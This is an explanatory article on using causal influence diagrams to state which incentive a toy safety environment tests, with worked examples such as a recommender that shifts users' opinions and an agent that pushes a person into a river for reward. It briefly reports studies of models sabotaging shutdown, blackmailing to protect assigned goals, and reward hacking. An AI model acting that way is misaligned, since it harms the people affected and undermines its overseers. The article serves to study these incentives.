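# Using causal influence diagrams to state which incentive a toy environment tests

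## Toy environments that test one claim, and the diagrams that describe them

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem that shows what an agent chooses, what it knows when it chooses, what earns it reward, and which variables connect the choice to the reward. Researchers in AI safety draw these diagrams to work out an agent's incentives, meaning the things it could change to better achieve its objective. One use is designing toy environments, which are very small simulated tasks that each test one claim about how an agent behaves. With a diagram, the designer can name the variable that the task gives the agent a reason to control, and can check whether the task accidentally gives it a similar reason to control another variable.

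In this literature, an agent is any system that picks actions to score well on an objective. Most of the examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a training algorithm adjusts a system to collect as much reward as possible through its actions.

Decision analysts originally developed influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. In *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), the decision-maker is instead a machine learning system with a known objective, and the analyst uses the diagram to predict what it will do. Causal influence diagrams add an idea from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their arrows stand for cause and effect, so an analyst can ask what would happen if someone changed one of the variables.

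### Why make the task small

When a model does something alarming in a rich simulated task, the action alone rarely shows why. A model that sabotages its own shutdown may be protecting itself, finishing its assignment, or guessing which of two conflicting instructions matters more. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined one such case and concluded that the environment had too many confounders (other possible causes of the same behaviour) to give good evidence of a survival drive.

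How often a model takes a harmful action is weak evidence of its motive. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) make this criticism of blackmail rates and similar statistics in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, and their experiment shows how much the rate depends on presentation. In every version, the model could preserve its assigned goal only by doing some harm, but the presentation ranged from a bare two-option question to a simulated mailbox that the model had to search. Asking for a tool call instead of free text raised the rate of harmful actions, and making the model discover the facts for itself lowered it. The low rates in the mailbox-like versions came mostly from runs in which the model never reached either option, which a reader who saw only the rate would probably have mistaken for restraint. The experiment tested only Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct,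 so the directions of these effects may not carry over to other models, but the difficulty of inferring a motive from a rate surely does.

In a toy environment, the designer removes all but a handful of variables, ideally until only one possible cause of the bad action remains. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, give this as their reason for studying reward hacking (getting high reward in a way the designer would not want) in three small environments. They write that multi-step reward hacking appears in "complex and hard-to-predict ways" in very realistic settings.

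*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents an early suite of such tasks. Each environment is a board of at most ten by ten cells and illustrates one safety problem, such as whether an agent will make a detour to press a button that disables its off-switch. The agent receives a reward but never sees a separate performance score, which captures what the designers wanted. Researchers still use the suite. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports tests of four language models on a text version, with prompts that describe neither the objective nor the safety property.

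Leike and colleagues concede that gridworlds, being so small, miss every difficulty that comes from complexity itself. An agent that behaves well on a ten-by-ten board has shown rather little. Their argument for using gridworlds is that an algorithm that misbehaves in so simple a setting is unlikely to do better in a complicated one. But a failure is informative about a particular claim only if the designer has removed the other possible causes, and nobody can check that when the only description of the environment is a phrase.

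### What a label leaves out

Take the phrase "tests manipulation", for a system that picks posts to show to a user. At least three different simulations could carry that label:

- The posts shift the user's political opinions, and users with stronger opinions click more.
- The posts shift the user's opinions just as much, but clicks depend only on how good the posts are.
- The user's opinions affect the clicks, but no post can alter them.

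The system gains by changing someone's opinions only if the posts affect those opinions and the opinions affect what the person clicks. If opinions don't affect clicks, a change of opinion is a side effect, though a researcher who measured opinions before and after could find the same change in either case. If the posts can't change opinions, the system can't manipulate anyone, even if it relies heavily on opinions to choose posts.

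To separate these cases, a statement has to specify what the agent chooses, what it sees before choosing, what earns it reward, and which variable it could use as a means to that reward. In the posts example, the statement could be that the system chooses which posts to show, sees whether the user follows politics, earns reward for clicks, and can raise the number of clicks by changing the user's opinion. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) makes the general point that incentives can be discussed precisely only with reference to an environment with a specific causal structure.

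The statement should also include the agent's options, which a label like "high-stakes scenario" leaves out. In the realistic tool-using tasks of *Instrumental Choices* (2026), making a forbidden shortcut more useful for the task had more effect on how often models took it than raising the stakes did. A description of the stakes alone would omit the factor with the larger effect.

### Drawing the diagram

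A CID is a directed acyclic graph, meaning a set of nodes joined by arrows in which no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point. Each node represents a variable and is one of three types, which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) draw as three different shapes in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*.

- A decision node, drawn as a square, is something the agent chooses, such as which posts to show.
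- A utility node, drawn as a diamond, is a number that the agent tries to make as large as possible on average, such as clicks. If there are several, the agent maximises the expected value of their sum.
- A structure node, drawn as a circle, is any other variable, such as the user's opinion. (Some papers call these chance nodes.)

An arrow's meaning depends on the type of node it points to. An arrow into a structure node or a utility node represents causal influence. An arrow into a decision node, usually drawn as a dotted or dashed line, is an information link, which means the agent observes the variable at the arrow's start before it chooses. If a variable has no such link to the decision, the agent does not observe it and cannot base its choice on it.

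The diagram for the posts has four nodes: whether the user follows politics, the posts, the user's opinion and the clicks. A dotted arrow runs from "follows politics" to the posts, since the system has this information about the user. Solid arrows run from "follows politics" to opinion, from the posts to both opinion and clicks, and from opinion to clicks.

A directed path follows the arrows forwards, as in posts → opinion → clicks, and influence travels only along such paths. No directed path leads from the posts to "follows politics", so the system cannot change whether the user follows politics, however much it might gain by doing so. A path from one variable to another means that the later variable can depend on the earlier one, but under the actual probabilities it may not. This is why, as Everitt and colleagues point out, a diagram can establish that an incentive is absent but never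 that one is present.

A causal influence diagram cannot contain loops, but it can still show users and recommenders influencing each other if each changing variable has a separate node for each moment. In an example from *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, the state of the world at time 1 and the agent's action both influence the state at time 2, which determines the reward. An information link from the earlier state to the action shows that the agent knows that state when it chooses the action.

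### Adding the numbers

The diagram leaves out the numbers that determine whether the system actually gains by shifting opinions. A structural causal influence model (SCIM) includes them. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* set out the model under this name, but the statistician Philip Dawid had proposed much the same model in 2002, calling it a "functional influence diagram".

Formally, a SCIM has four parts, ⟨*G*, *E*, *F*, *P*⟩. *G* is the CID. *E* is a set of chance terms, one for each variable, that stand for whatever the diagram does not model. *F* contains a function for every variable except the decisions, and each function computes its variable from the nodes with arrows into it and its chance term. *P* gives the probabilities of the chance terms, which are independent of one another. The agent supplies the functions for the decisions.

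Adding some invented numbers turns the posts diagram into a SCIM. Half of users follow politics. A user's opinion becomes strong if the user follows politics and the system shows political posts. Otherwise, it is mild. Political posts get 6 clicks from a user with a strong opinion and 2 from a user with a mild one. Apolitical posts get 3 clicks from any user.

A policy is a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it chooses, possibly with some randomness. "Show everyone political posts" is a policy, and so is "show political posts to users who follow politics and apolitical posts to everyone else". An optimal policy π maximises the expected total utility 𝔼<sub>π</sub>[𝒰], where 𝒰 is the sum of the utility nodes. Showing everyone political posts gives an average of ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 4 clicks, and showing everyone apolitical posts gives 3. Matching the posts to the user is optimal, with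 an average of ½ × 6 + ½ × 3 = 4.5. Without the information link, the system would have to treat all users alike, and the best it could do would be 4.

An intervention, written do(*X* = *x*), replaces the function that normally determines *X* with the constant *x*. Variables downstream of *X* still respond to it as usual, but the variables that used to determine *X* no longer affect it. Suppose the system follows the matching policy and an experimenter keeps every user's opinion mild. Users who follow politics still get political posts but now click only twice, so the average falls from 4.5 to ½ × 2 + ½ × 3 = 2.5.

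Observing a mild opinion gives a different average from setting the opinion to mild. Under the matching policy, the only users with mild opinions are those who do not follow politics, and they get apolitical posts and click 3 times. Selecting those users from the data therefore gives an average of 3 clicks, while making everybody's opinion mild gives 2.5. The analysis of incentives needs the average from setting the variable, because it concerns what the agent would gain or lose if a variable were different.

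### The barging environment

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, built a toy environment in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent takes the long route, the ice cream has melted and is worth little by the time it arrives. A person is standing on the short route, next to a river, and the agent can barge them into the water.

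The person's position is an example of what Farquhar and colleagues call delicate state, a part of the world that is hard to specify a suitable reward for and easy for an agent to use harmfully. They have more realistic cases in mind, such as a user's preferences or political beliefs. The agent has three actions, and the effect of each depends on where the person is.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
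|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1; the episode ends | Reward 1; the episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10; the episode ends |
| Barge | The person goes into the river; reward 0 | Nothing happens |

Each episode begins with the person on the path. An agent that maximises reward barges and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. The designers want it to take the long way, even though the ice cream melts. They deliberately gave no reward for barging itself, because an agent that earned a point for every push would have an incentive to push people even if it had none to take the short way.

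Farquhar and colleagues draw a general diagram for problems with delicate state and no separate one for barging, but the rules determine what it looks like. Two actions are enough, because the best plan takes two. The nodes are the first action (a square), the person's position after that action (a circle), the second action (another square) and the total reward (a diamond). The starting position never varies, so it needs no node. There are five arrows:

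- First action → position, because barging moves the person.
- Position → second action, an information link, because the agent sees where the person is before it acts again.
- Position → reward, because the short way pays only if the person is in the river.
- Second action → reward, because the agent still has to take the short way to collect the 10.
- First action → reward, because taking the long way at once pays 1 and ends the episode.

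The last arrow is easy to forget if you picture the environment as "barge, then walk", but without it the diagram lacks the option that the designers want the agent to choose.

Two functions complete the SCIM. The position is "river" if the first action is to barge, and "path" otherwise. The reward is 1 if the first action is the long way, whatever the second action would have been. Otherwise, it is 10 if the second action is the short way and the person is in the river, 1 if the second action is the long way, and 0 in all other cases. Nothing is random, so the functions need no chance terms.

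Three directed paths lead from the first action to the reward: one through the person's position, one through the position and then the second action, and one direct arrow. The environment tests the claim that an agent will move a person out of the way because having the person elsewhere increases the reward. The intended path is therefore first action → position → reward, and any other path that could lead an agent to barge would be a rival path.

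Barging is a good test of that claim if the intended incentive is present, meaning that with these payoffs an agent really does gain by way of the person's position, and if no other incentive present could produce the same behaviour. Without the intended incentive, an agent that leaves the person alone has not resisted any temptation. An agent that barges may be doing so for a reason unrelated to the claim if another incentive is present.

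## The graphical tests for control and instrumental control

An agent has a reason to change a variable only if a different value would bring it more utility and its own decision can affect that value. A variable has value of control if the agent could get more utility by setting it, even if the agent cannot actually do so. An instrumental control incentive (ICI) requires that the agent's decision affects its utility through the variable. Both concepts have a test that uses only the arrows of the diagram.

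### Value of control

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define value of control by comparing two maximum utilities. A variable *X* has positive value of control if

max<sub>π</sub> 𝔼<sub>π</sub>[𝒰] < max<sub>π, *g*</sub> 𝔼<sub>π</sub>[𝒰<sub>*g*</sub>].

The left side is the highest expected utility the agent can achieve in the environment as it stands. On the right, the agent also chooses *g*, a replacement for the function that normally determines *X*. The replacement may use only the original function's inputs, which are the nodes with arrows into *X* and the chance term of *X*. Since *g* can be a constant, do(*X* = *x*) is a special case.

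In the numerical posts example, the best policy averages 4.5 clicks per user. If the system could also decide who follows politics, it would make everyone follow it, show everyone political posts and average 6. So "follows politics" has a positive value of control, 1.5 clicks per user, even though the system cannot change it.

A directed path from a variable to a utility node is necessary for value of control, but not sufficient. Without such a path, changing the variable cannot change the utility. But if every such path runs through an information link into the decision, and the agent has no use for the information, the variable still can't have value of control.

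### Information links that an optimal agent can ignore

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat to get as fit as possible. The best number depends on how active the person is, which the system cannot observe. It sees a step count from a fitness tracker and a noisy estimate of the distance walked, calculated from the step count alone. The step count is evidence about the person's activity, but the distance estimate adds no information once the system has the step count.

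The rule for working this out from a graph is called d-separation. Information can travel against the arrows as well as along them (wet ground is evidence of rain), so the rule covers every path between two nodes, whichever way its arrows point. Whether a path carries information depends on which variables the agent already knows:

- In a chain (*A* → *B* → *C*) or a fork (*A* ← *B* → *C*), knowing *B* blocks the path.
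- In a collider (*A* → *B* ← *C*), the path is blocked unless the agent knows *B* or something downstream of *B*. For example, burglars and earthquakes occur independently, but both can set off an alarm. Someone who hears the alarm and then learns of an earthquake has less reason to suspect a burglar.

Two nodes are d-separated if every path between them is blocked. Learning the value of one then gives the agent no new information about the other, for any probabilities consistent with the diagram.

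An observation *X* is nonrequisite if it is d-separated from every utility node that the decision *D* can affect, given *D* and the agent's other observations. In symbols, *X* ⊥ **U**<sup>*D*</sup> | (**Pa**<sup>*D*</sup> ∪ {*D*} \ {*X*}), where **Pa**<sup>*D*</sup> is the set of observations and **U**<sup>*D*</sup> is the set of those utility nodes. Any other observation is requisite. The distance estimate is nonrequisite because the step count or the recommendation itself blocks every path from it to the person's fitness. The step count is requisite because it is connected to fitness through the person's activity, which the system does not observe.

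Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations produces the minimal reduction of the diagram. These links can be deleted safely because there is always an optimal policy that uses only requisite observations. A diagram with one decision admits positive value of control for *X* if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from *X* to a utility node. "Admits" means that *X* has positive value of control for at least one set of numbers compatible with the diagram.

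In the calorie example, removing the distance estimate's information link removes its only directed path to fitness, so the system could gain nothing by altering the estimate. The step count still has a path to fitness through the recommendation. Here Everitt and colleagues distinguish two reasons for wanting control. Making the person more active would raise fitness directly, while updating the tracker's firmware would give the system a more accurate step count and so a better recommendation. The difference matters in any toy environment that contains a sensor, because an agent that interferes with the sensor may only be trying to get more accurate information.

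### Two copies of the decision

An instrumental control incentive (ICI) concerns whether the agent would use the influence it already has over a variable. Giving the agent full control of the variable would not test this. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the ICI in an Alignment Forum post, using a thought experiment in which the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through *X*, and the other affects it in every other way. If the copy that acts through *X* makes a difference to the agent's utility, there is an ICI on *X*.

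In the posts example, one copy would determine which posts shape the user's opinion, and the other would determine which posts the user can click on. If the user follows politics, the optimal policy shows them political posts, their opinion becomes strong, and they click 6 times. If the user could click on the same political posts but had the mild opinion that apolitical posts would have produced, they would click only 2 times, so there is an ICI on the user's opinion.

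Everitt and colleagues write this as a condition on every optimal policy π\*:

𝔼<sub>π\*</sub>[𝒰<sub>*X*<sub>*d*</sub></sub> | **pa**<sup>*D*</sup>] ≠ 𝔼<sub>π\*</sub>[𝒰 | **pa**<sup>*D*</sup>].

Here **pa**<sup>*D*</sup> is the decision context, the values that the agent observes before it chooses. *X*<sub>*d*</sub> is the value that *X* would have if the agent chose *d*, and 𝒰<sub>*X*<sub>*d*</sub></sub> is the total utility if *X* has that value while the policy determines the decision as usual. This is a nested counterfactual, because the value that *X* would have under *d* is used to define a second hypothetical, the utility that would result from that value.

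The incentive can differ between decision contexts. A user who does not follow politics has a mild opinion whatever the system shows, and gives 3 clicks under the optimal policy either way. The model therefore has an ICI on opinion for only half of its users.

The "≠" covers losses as well as gains. Suppose political posts get 5 clicks and annoy the user, apolitical posts get 3 and annoy nobody, and an annoyed user clicks once less on anything. The system shows political posts and gets 4 clicks. If it could show the same posts to a calm user, it would get 5. Since 5 ≠ 4, there is an ICI on the user's mood, even though annoying the user reduces clicks. A designer who wants to test whether an agent will change a variable *for the sake of* reward must therefore also check the direction of the difference.

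The definition doesn't specify which alternative decision *d* to use. "Some *d*" is the natural reading, since the proof in *Agent Incentives* uses a single alternative, *d* = 0. If the condition had to hold for every *d*, no model would ever have an ICI, because some optimal policy always makes a definite choice in each context, and substituting that same choice changes nothing. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) extends the definition to sets of variables but still leaves *d* unspecified, and its proof also relies on one value.

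Even "some *d*" is ambiguous if several decisions are equally good. For example, a user's taste might follow whatever they are shown, cats or dogs, and the user might click only if the posts match their taste. Cat posts and dog posts are then both optimal. For each policy, the only *d* that makes a difference is the other kind of post, so no single *d* works for both. There is an ICI on taste if each optimal policy can have its own *d*, but not if they must all share one. Allowing each policy its own *d* seems better to me, since the user's taste affects the clicks under either policy, but a designer can avoid the question by choosing rewards that leave only one optimal decision.

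### The path test

The graphical criterion for an ICI is easier to apply than the definition. A diagram with one decision admits an ICI on *X* if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through *X* to a utility node. The minimal reduction isn't needed for this test because it removes only information links, which lead into the decision. The diagram has no loops, so a path that starts at the decision cannot include one of these links.

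The test is sound, meaning that it never rules out an incentive that could be there. If no directed path runs from the decision through *X* to a utility node, then either the decision cannot reach *X* or *X* cannot reach a utility node. In the first case, *X*<sub>*d*</sub> equals *X* for every alternative *d*. In the second, changing *X* does not change the utility. Either way, 𝒰<sub>*X*<sub>*d*</sub></sub> equals 𝒰 for every setting of the chance terms, so the averages are equal. This argument does not depend on the functions or the probabilities, so a designer who finds no such path can change every number in the environment without creating an ICI on *X*.

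The test is also complete, meaning that wherever there is a path, the incentive exists for some choice of parameters. Everitt and colleagues prove this by constructing an example. The decision is 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal choice is 1. Replacing the value of *X* with the one it would have under *d* = 0 lowers the utility from 1 to 0.

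Completeness guarantees that no test that uses the graph alone can be sharper. It does not guarantee anything about a particular environment, because the proof uses numbers chosen to make the result hold. Suppose the designers of the barging environment cut the reward for the short way from 10 to ½. The graph keeps all five arrows, but the agent can now do no better than take the long way at once for a reward of 1. It gets that reward wherever the person is standing, so there is no longer an ICI on the person's position.

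Researchers therefore distinguish between a graph that *admits* an incentive and a fully specified model that *has* one. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the graph also cannot show which of two incentives is stronger.

### Environments with more than one decision

The theorem covers a single decision, but the barging agent makes two. Carey shows that the test can still be applied to one decision by treating all the others as chance nodes. If the path test fails in that graph, there can be no ICI at that decision, however the agent makes its other choices. The first action in the barging environment passes the test, because there is still a path from the action through the person's position to the reward.

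When a task has several decisions, whether the agent really has an incentive at one of them may depend on what it does at the others. Carey's example is a lock with two dials and the combination 9-9. If the agent sets the first dial to 9, it has an ICI on the position of the second dial, because a 9 there opens the lock. If it sets the first dial to 8, the position of the second dial doesn't matter. Barging is similar, since moving the person helps the agent only if it will take the short way afterwards. A designer who reports an ICI in a task with several decisions should therefore state what they assume about the other decisions. Designers usually assume that the agent makes them optimally, but a partly trained agent may not.

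### The recommender diagram

The main safety example in *Agent Incentives* is a fuller version of the posts diagram. The user's original opinions replace "follows politics", and the system observes only a model of those opinions when it chooses what to show. The other arrows are the same, and what the user thinks after seeing the posts is called "influenced opinions".

The designers want posts that suit each user's interests, but they do not want the system to manipulate people into clicking. Everitt and colleagues suggest, for example, that the system could raise the click rate with posts that provoke strong emotions, because it may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on.

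Every observation in this diagram is requisite, so the minimal reduction is the same as the original. The two tests give these results, with the last column showing what happens if the designers change the reward from actual clicks to predicted ones:

| Variable | Value of control, rewarding clicks | ICI, rewarding clicks | ICI, rewarding predicted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Admitted | Ruled out | Ruled out |
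| Model of the opinions | Admitted | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Influenced opinions | Admitted | Admitted | Ruled out |
| Clicks, or predicted clicks | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |

The original opinions have a directed path to the clicks, so a system that could choose its users' opinions in advance might well gain from doing so. No directed path leads from the posts to the original opinions, which rules out an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on them. The influenced opinions lie on the path posts → influenced opinions → clicks, so the diagram admits an ICI on them.

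To remove that incentive, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The posts still affect the user's opinions, but the opinions no longer affect the reward. The system still has an ICI on the predicted clicks, which the designers want because it gives the system a reason to choose posts the user would like.

The new diagram describes the real system only if the predictions are about the user as they were before the system showed them anything. A model trained on long browsing sessions could learn that inflammatory posts make people click more on whatever follows. Its predictions would then include the effect of changed opinions, and the reward would again favour changing the user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw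 it on its own.

Carey describes a variant that rewards the clicks the user would give if they had seen only inert posts, which leave opinions unchanged. Nobody can observe those clicks, since the real user has seen the real posts. The designers would have to infer them, which requires further assumptions about how preferences change.

### Changing names, and which concept to use

Earlier papers use different names for these concepts. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues used "intervention incentive" for what is now called value of control, and "reduced graph" for the minimal reduction. In 2020, members of the same group introduced the narrower concept, based on the nested counterfactual, as a "control incentive". *Agent Incentives* adopted "value of control" and "instrumental control incentive" in 2021. The 2020 term is the most likely to mislead, because "control incentive" sounds like value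 of control but means an instrumental control incentive.

An example from the 2019 paper shows why the narrower concept was needed. Suppose a question-answering system earns reward for correct predictions. If people act on its answers, it may be able to make a prediction come true by announcing it, as when a respected system forecasts a company's bankruptcy and investors pull out their money. Stuart Armstrong's proposed remedy, the counterfactual oracle, uses a coin toss for each question. On heads, people read the answer and the system always gets a reward of 0. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system gets 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.

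The path test shows that there is no ICI on either heads or tails. On heads, no arrow leads from the world to the reward, and on tails, no arrow leads from the answer to the world, so neither case has a complete path from the answer through the world to the reward. This result is more useful than the one from value of control. On tails, the state of the world still affects the reward and so still admits positive value of control, and an analyst who looked only at that would conclude that the remedy had half failed.

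The ICI is the concept to use for a toy environment, because the environment is supposed to show what an agent does with the actions it has. Value of control can mislead about this in two ways. It can be positive for variables the agent cannot change, like the original opinions, and it can be zero where the incentive is most obvious. In the barging environment, the person's position has no value of control because the agent can already put the person in the river without losing any reward. Being able to place the person anywhere would not raise the agent's best total above 10.

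Everitt and colleagues call the ICI a refinement of value of control. This is accurate for graphs, since any variable on a path from the decision to the utility also has a path to the utility. But a fully specified model can have an ICI on a variable with no value of control, as the barging environment does.

Value of control is still useful when the diagram may be incomplete. The 2019 paper mentions a Super Mario game in which the right sequence of button presses makes the game run arbitrary code, an influence that no designer would have drawn. If a variable has value of control but no ICI, an agent could exploit it by finding a route that is missing from the diagram. This is a small worry in a gridworld where the designer wrote every rule, but a larger one when a language model has access to real software.

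### Harmless variables on the path

One complaint about the path test is that it flags every variable between the decision and the utility, including harmless ones. In the recommender, it flags the clicks as well as the opinions. For the first action in the barging environment, it flags the second action and the reward as well as the person's position. The designer still has to identify which of these candidates the environment is about.

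Definitions of intention are more selective. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) and Ward and colleagues (2024) both proposed one, and Carey shows that the two come down to the same idea. Suppose that *X* is guaranteed to turn out as it would under the agent's actual policy, whatever the agent does. If some inferior policy would then do at least as well as the actual one, the agent's influence on *X* was part of what made the actual policy worth choosing. Formally, for an optimal policy π\* and an inferior policy π′, the condition is

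𝔼<sub>π′</sub>[𝒰<sub>*X*<sub>π\*</sub></sub>] ≥ 𝔼<sub>π\*</sub>[𝒰].

If it takes several variables together to meet the condition, the intention covers only a set from which none can be dropped.

An agent that barges meets this condition. If the person were going to end up in the river anyway, an agent that never barged could take the short way and collect the full 10. The system that annoys its users does not meet it. If the users were going to be annoyed anyway, apolitical posts would get 2 clicks and political posts would still get 4, so political posts would remain the better choice. The definition of intention therefore distinguishes two cases that the definition of an ICI treats alike.

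This definition of intent can also leave out too much. In the original posts example, guaranteeing that users who follow politics have strong opinions would not increase the clicks from showing them apolitical posts, which get 3 clicks from any user. By this definition, the system does not intend to influence opinions, although it gets 6 clicks instead of 2 from these users because their opinions are strong.

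Carey calls the existing idea additive intent and adds a subtractive version. A system has subtractive intent to influence *X* if its optimal policy would do no better than an inferior one after losing its influence on *X*. If every opinion stayed mild, the matching policy's average would fall from 4.5 clicks to 2.5, which is less than the 3 that apolitical posts would get from everyone. So the system has subtractive intent to influence opinions, and the annoying system has neither kind of intent.

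Neither kind of intent gives a better graphical test. Carey proves that a diagram admits either kind under exactly the same condition as an instrumental control incentive (ICI), which is a directed path from the decision through the variable to a utility node. The graph alone therefore can't distinguish harmless variables on the path from the one that matters. To do that, a designer has to use the model's probabilities and utilities.

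Carey also evaluates intent in a model of the agent's beliefs, whereas an instrumental control incentive (ICI) concerns the actual environment. The two can differ when an agent has misunderstood the rules of a toy environment.

### Side effects

An instrumental control incentive (ICI) doesn't capture harm that earns the agent nothing. When opinions don't affect clicks, there is no ICI on opinion, however much the posts change opinions. That is appropriate for an environment that tests a claim about motives, but it is a serious omission in one that measures harm.

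Carey introduces impact incentives to cover both kinds of influence. The definition needs a baseline policy, such as showing inert posts, and a measure of distance. There is an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves it further than some threshold from the value it would have under the baseline. (The printed definition restricts the concept to variables that are not downstream of the decision. This must be a slip, because Carey's own theorem requires the reverse.)

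A diagram admits an impact incentive on a variable if and only if the variable and at least one utility node are both downstream of the decision. The variable and the utility node need not be on the same path. In a small environment, the decision can usually affect almost everything, so this condition rules out very little. The concept is therefore more helpful for listing what to measure than for isolating a cause.

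Designers sometimes try to limit side effects by subtracting a penalty from the reward when a variable strays from its baseline. Carey points out that this creates an ICI on the variable, since the agent gains by keeping it at its baseline. A recommender with such a penalty would have a reason to counteract anyone else who was changing users' opinions, for instance by suppressing posts from political campaigners. Sometimes designers want this effect. But a penalty added to a toy environment as a precaution also adds a path from the decision to the utility, so the agent may act because of the penalty rather than the incentive under test.

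Whether a variable is subject to an ICI or is only a side effect can also depend on how the analyst draws the agent. Carey credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with an example that uses Q-learning, in which a system learns to estimate the reward from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the analyst treats the whole system as an agent that maximises reward, the next state of the world lies on the path from action to reward, and the diagram admits an ICI on it. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, its utility is the estimate itself, and the next state becomes a side effect. Both diagrams describe the same physical system, which could do just as much damage in either case. The soundness of a designer's claim that an environment has no ICI on some variable therefore depends on how well the designer chose the agent and its utility.

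### Reliance on an observation

Two related concepts describe what an agent uses rather than what it changes. A variable has value of information if the agent could get more utility by observing it before choosing. A variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, changing it would change the decision in some circumstances. A diagram admits a response incentive on a variable if the diagram's minimal reduction has a directed path from the variable to the decision.

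These tests help when a designer suspects that an agent will rely on something it should ignore. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their hypothetical population, gender has no effect on grades. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the quality of their education. The link from gender to the prediction is nonrequisite, so the system has no incentive to respond to gender. It can have an incentive to respond to race, even though race is not an input, because race affects which school the student attends. Removing the school from the inputs removes that incentive.

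## Calculating whether the intended incentive is present

The path test can often rule out an incentive from the diagram alone, which is enough for a designer who wants to keep that incentive out of a toy environment. But a diagram can never prove that an incentive is present. A designer who wants the environment to contain one has to check by calculation, putting the environment's actual numbers into the definition of an instrumental control incentive (ICI).

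### The procedure

For a variable *X*, the calculation has five steps:

1. Write down the function for every variable except the decisions, and the probability of every chance event.
2. If the task has several decisions, choose one to study and fix a policy for the later ones. The later decisions then become ordinary variables.
3. Find every policy for the chosen decision that gives the highest expected utility.
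4. For each of these policies, pick an alternative action *d* and work out what value *X* would have had if the agent had taken it. Put that value in place of the real one. The agent still takes its original action and every chance event turns out as before, but anything downstream of *X* responds to the new value.
5. Compare the expected utility with and without the replacement. If the two differ for every optimal policy, the model has an ICI on *X*.

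If the agent observes something before it acts, the designer repeats steps 4 and 5 for each possible observation.

The usual way to do step 2 is to start from the last decision, find the best action for each possible observation, and work backwards. Farquhar and colleagues instead use the policy the agent currently expects its future self to follow, which may be far from optimal during training.

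Step 4 isolates what Pearl calls a natural indirect effect, the part of an action's effect that passes through one chosen variable. This is hard to measure in the real world because nobody can rerun the same events with one variable changed. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally can't identify such effects beyond a single time step without further assumptions, but that designers can make those assumptions in a simulation. The designer of a toy environment wrote the code and can rerun an episode with the same random numbers.

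### Barging, worked through

In the barging environment, the decision under study is the first action, and *X* is the person's position after it. The rule for the second action is to take the short way if the person is in the river and the long way otherwise. This rule is optimal because the long way gives a reward of 1 in either case, while the short way gives 10 if the person is in the river and 0 if the person is on the path.

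With that rule fixed, the agent has only three options, so every total is easy to list. The last two columns give the total if the person were in a particular place regardless of the first action.

| First action | Total reward | Total with the person on the path | Total with the person in the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Take the short way | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Barge | 10 | 1 | 10 |

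In the "short way" row, the person blocks the short way at first, so the agent's attempt to take it does nothing. The agent then takes the long way for a reward of 1. If the person had been in the river, the agent would have taken the short way at the second step and got 10.

Barging is the only optimal first action. If the agent had taken the long way, the person would have stayed on the path, so the replacement value is "path". An agent that barges but still finds the person on the path takes the long way and gets 1 instead of 10, so the model has an ICI on the person's position, with a gap of 9. Using the short way as the alternative action gives the same result, because it also leaves the person on the path.

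Readers can check two of these figures against the original paper, where Farquhar and colleagues give a return of 10 for barging and then taking the short way, and 1 for taking the long way. The third figure, the 1 after the replacement, depends on letting the second action respond to the replacement. If the designer mistakenly kept the second action at "short way" while moving the person back to the path, the total would be 0 and the gap would be 10, which is the gap for an agent that can't adapt to what it sees.

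When events depend on chance, the calculation uses average totals. If the person keeps their balance one time in five, barging gives an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2. The total with the person on the path is still 1, so the gap is 7.2.

The value of control over the person's position, by contrast, is 10 − 10 = 0, because the agent can already move the person without a penalty. If barging carried a 2-point penalty, the best total would be 8, and penalty-free control of the person's position would be worth 10 − 8 = 2, which is the penalty the agent would avoid by not having to push the person itself. The gap for the ICI would still be 9, because the agent would get 8 with the person in the river and −1 with the person on the path.

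### Changing the payoff

Lowering the reward for the short way from 10 to 1 leaves the diagram unchanged but makes every entry in the table 1, so the ICI disappears, as it did with the payoff of ½.

More generally, if the short way gives a reward of *r*, there is an ICI only when *r* is greater than 1, and the gap is then *r* − 1. A reward of 1.01 creates an ICI, though the gap is only 0.01.

The drawback of testing with a payoff of 1 is that all three first actions are equally good, so an optimal agent might still barge. Subtracting 0.1 points for every action solves this, because taking the long way at once then gives 0.9 and every plan with two actions gives at most 0.8. With the original payoff of 10, this leaves the gap at 9, since the agent takes two actions wherever the person is.

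### Changing the later policy

The result also depends on the policy chosen in step 2. With the original payoff of 10, these are the results for four different second-step policies:

| Second action | Best first action | Total | Total with the person on the path | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short way if the person is in the river, otherwise long way | Barge | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Always the short way | Barge | 10 | 0 | 10 |
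| Always the long way | Any | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One of the three actions at random | Barge | 3.67 | 0.33 | 3.33 |

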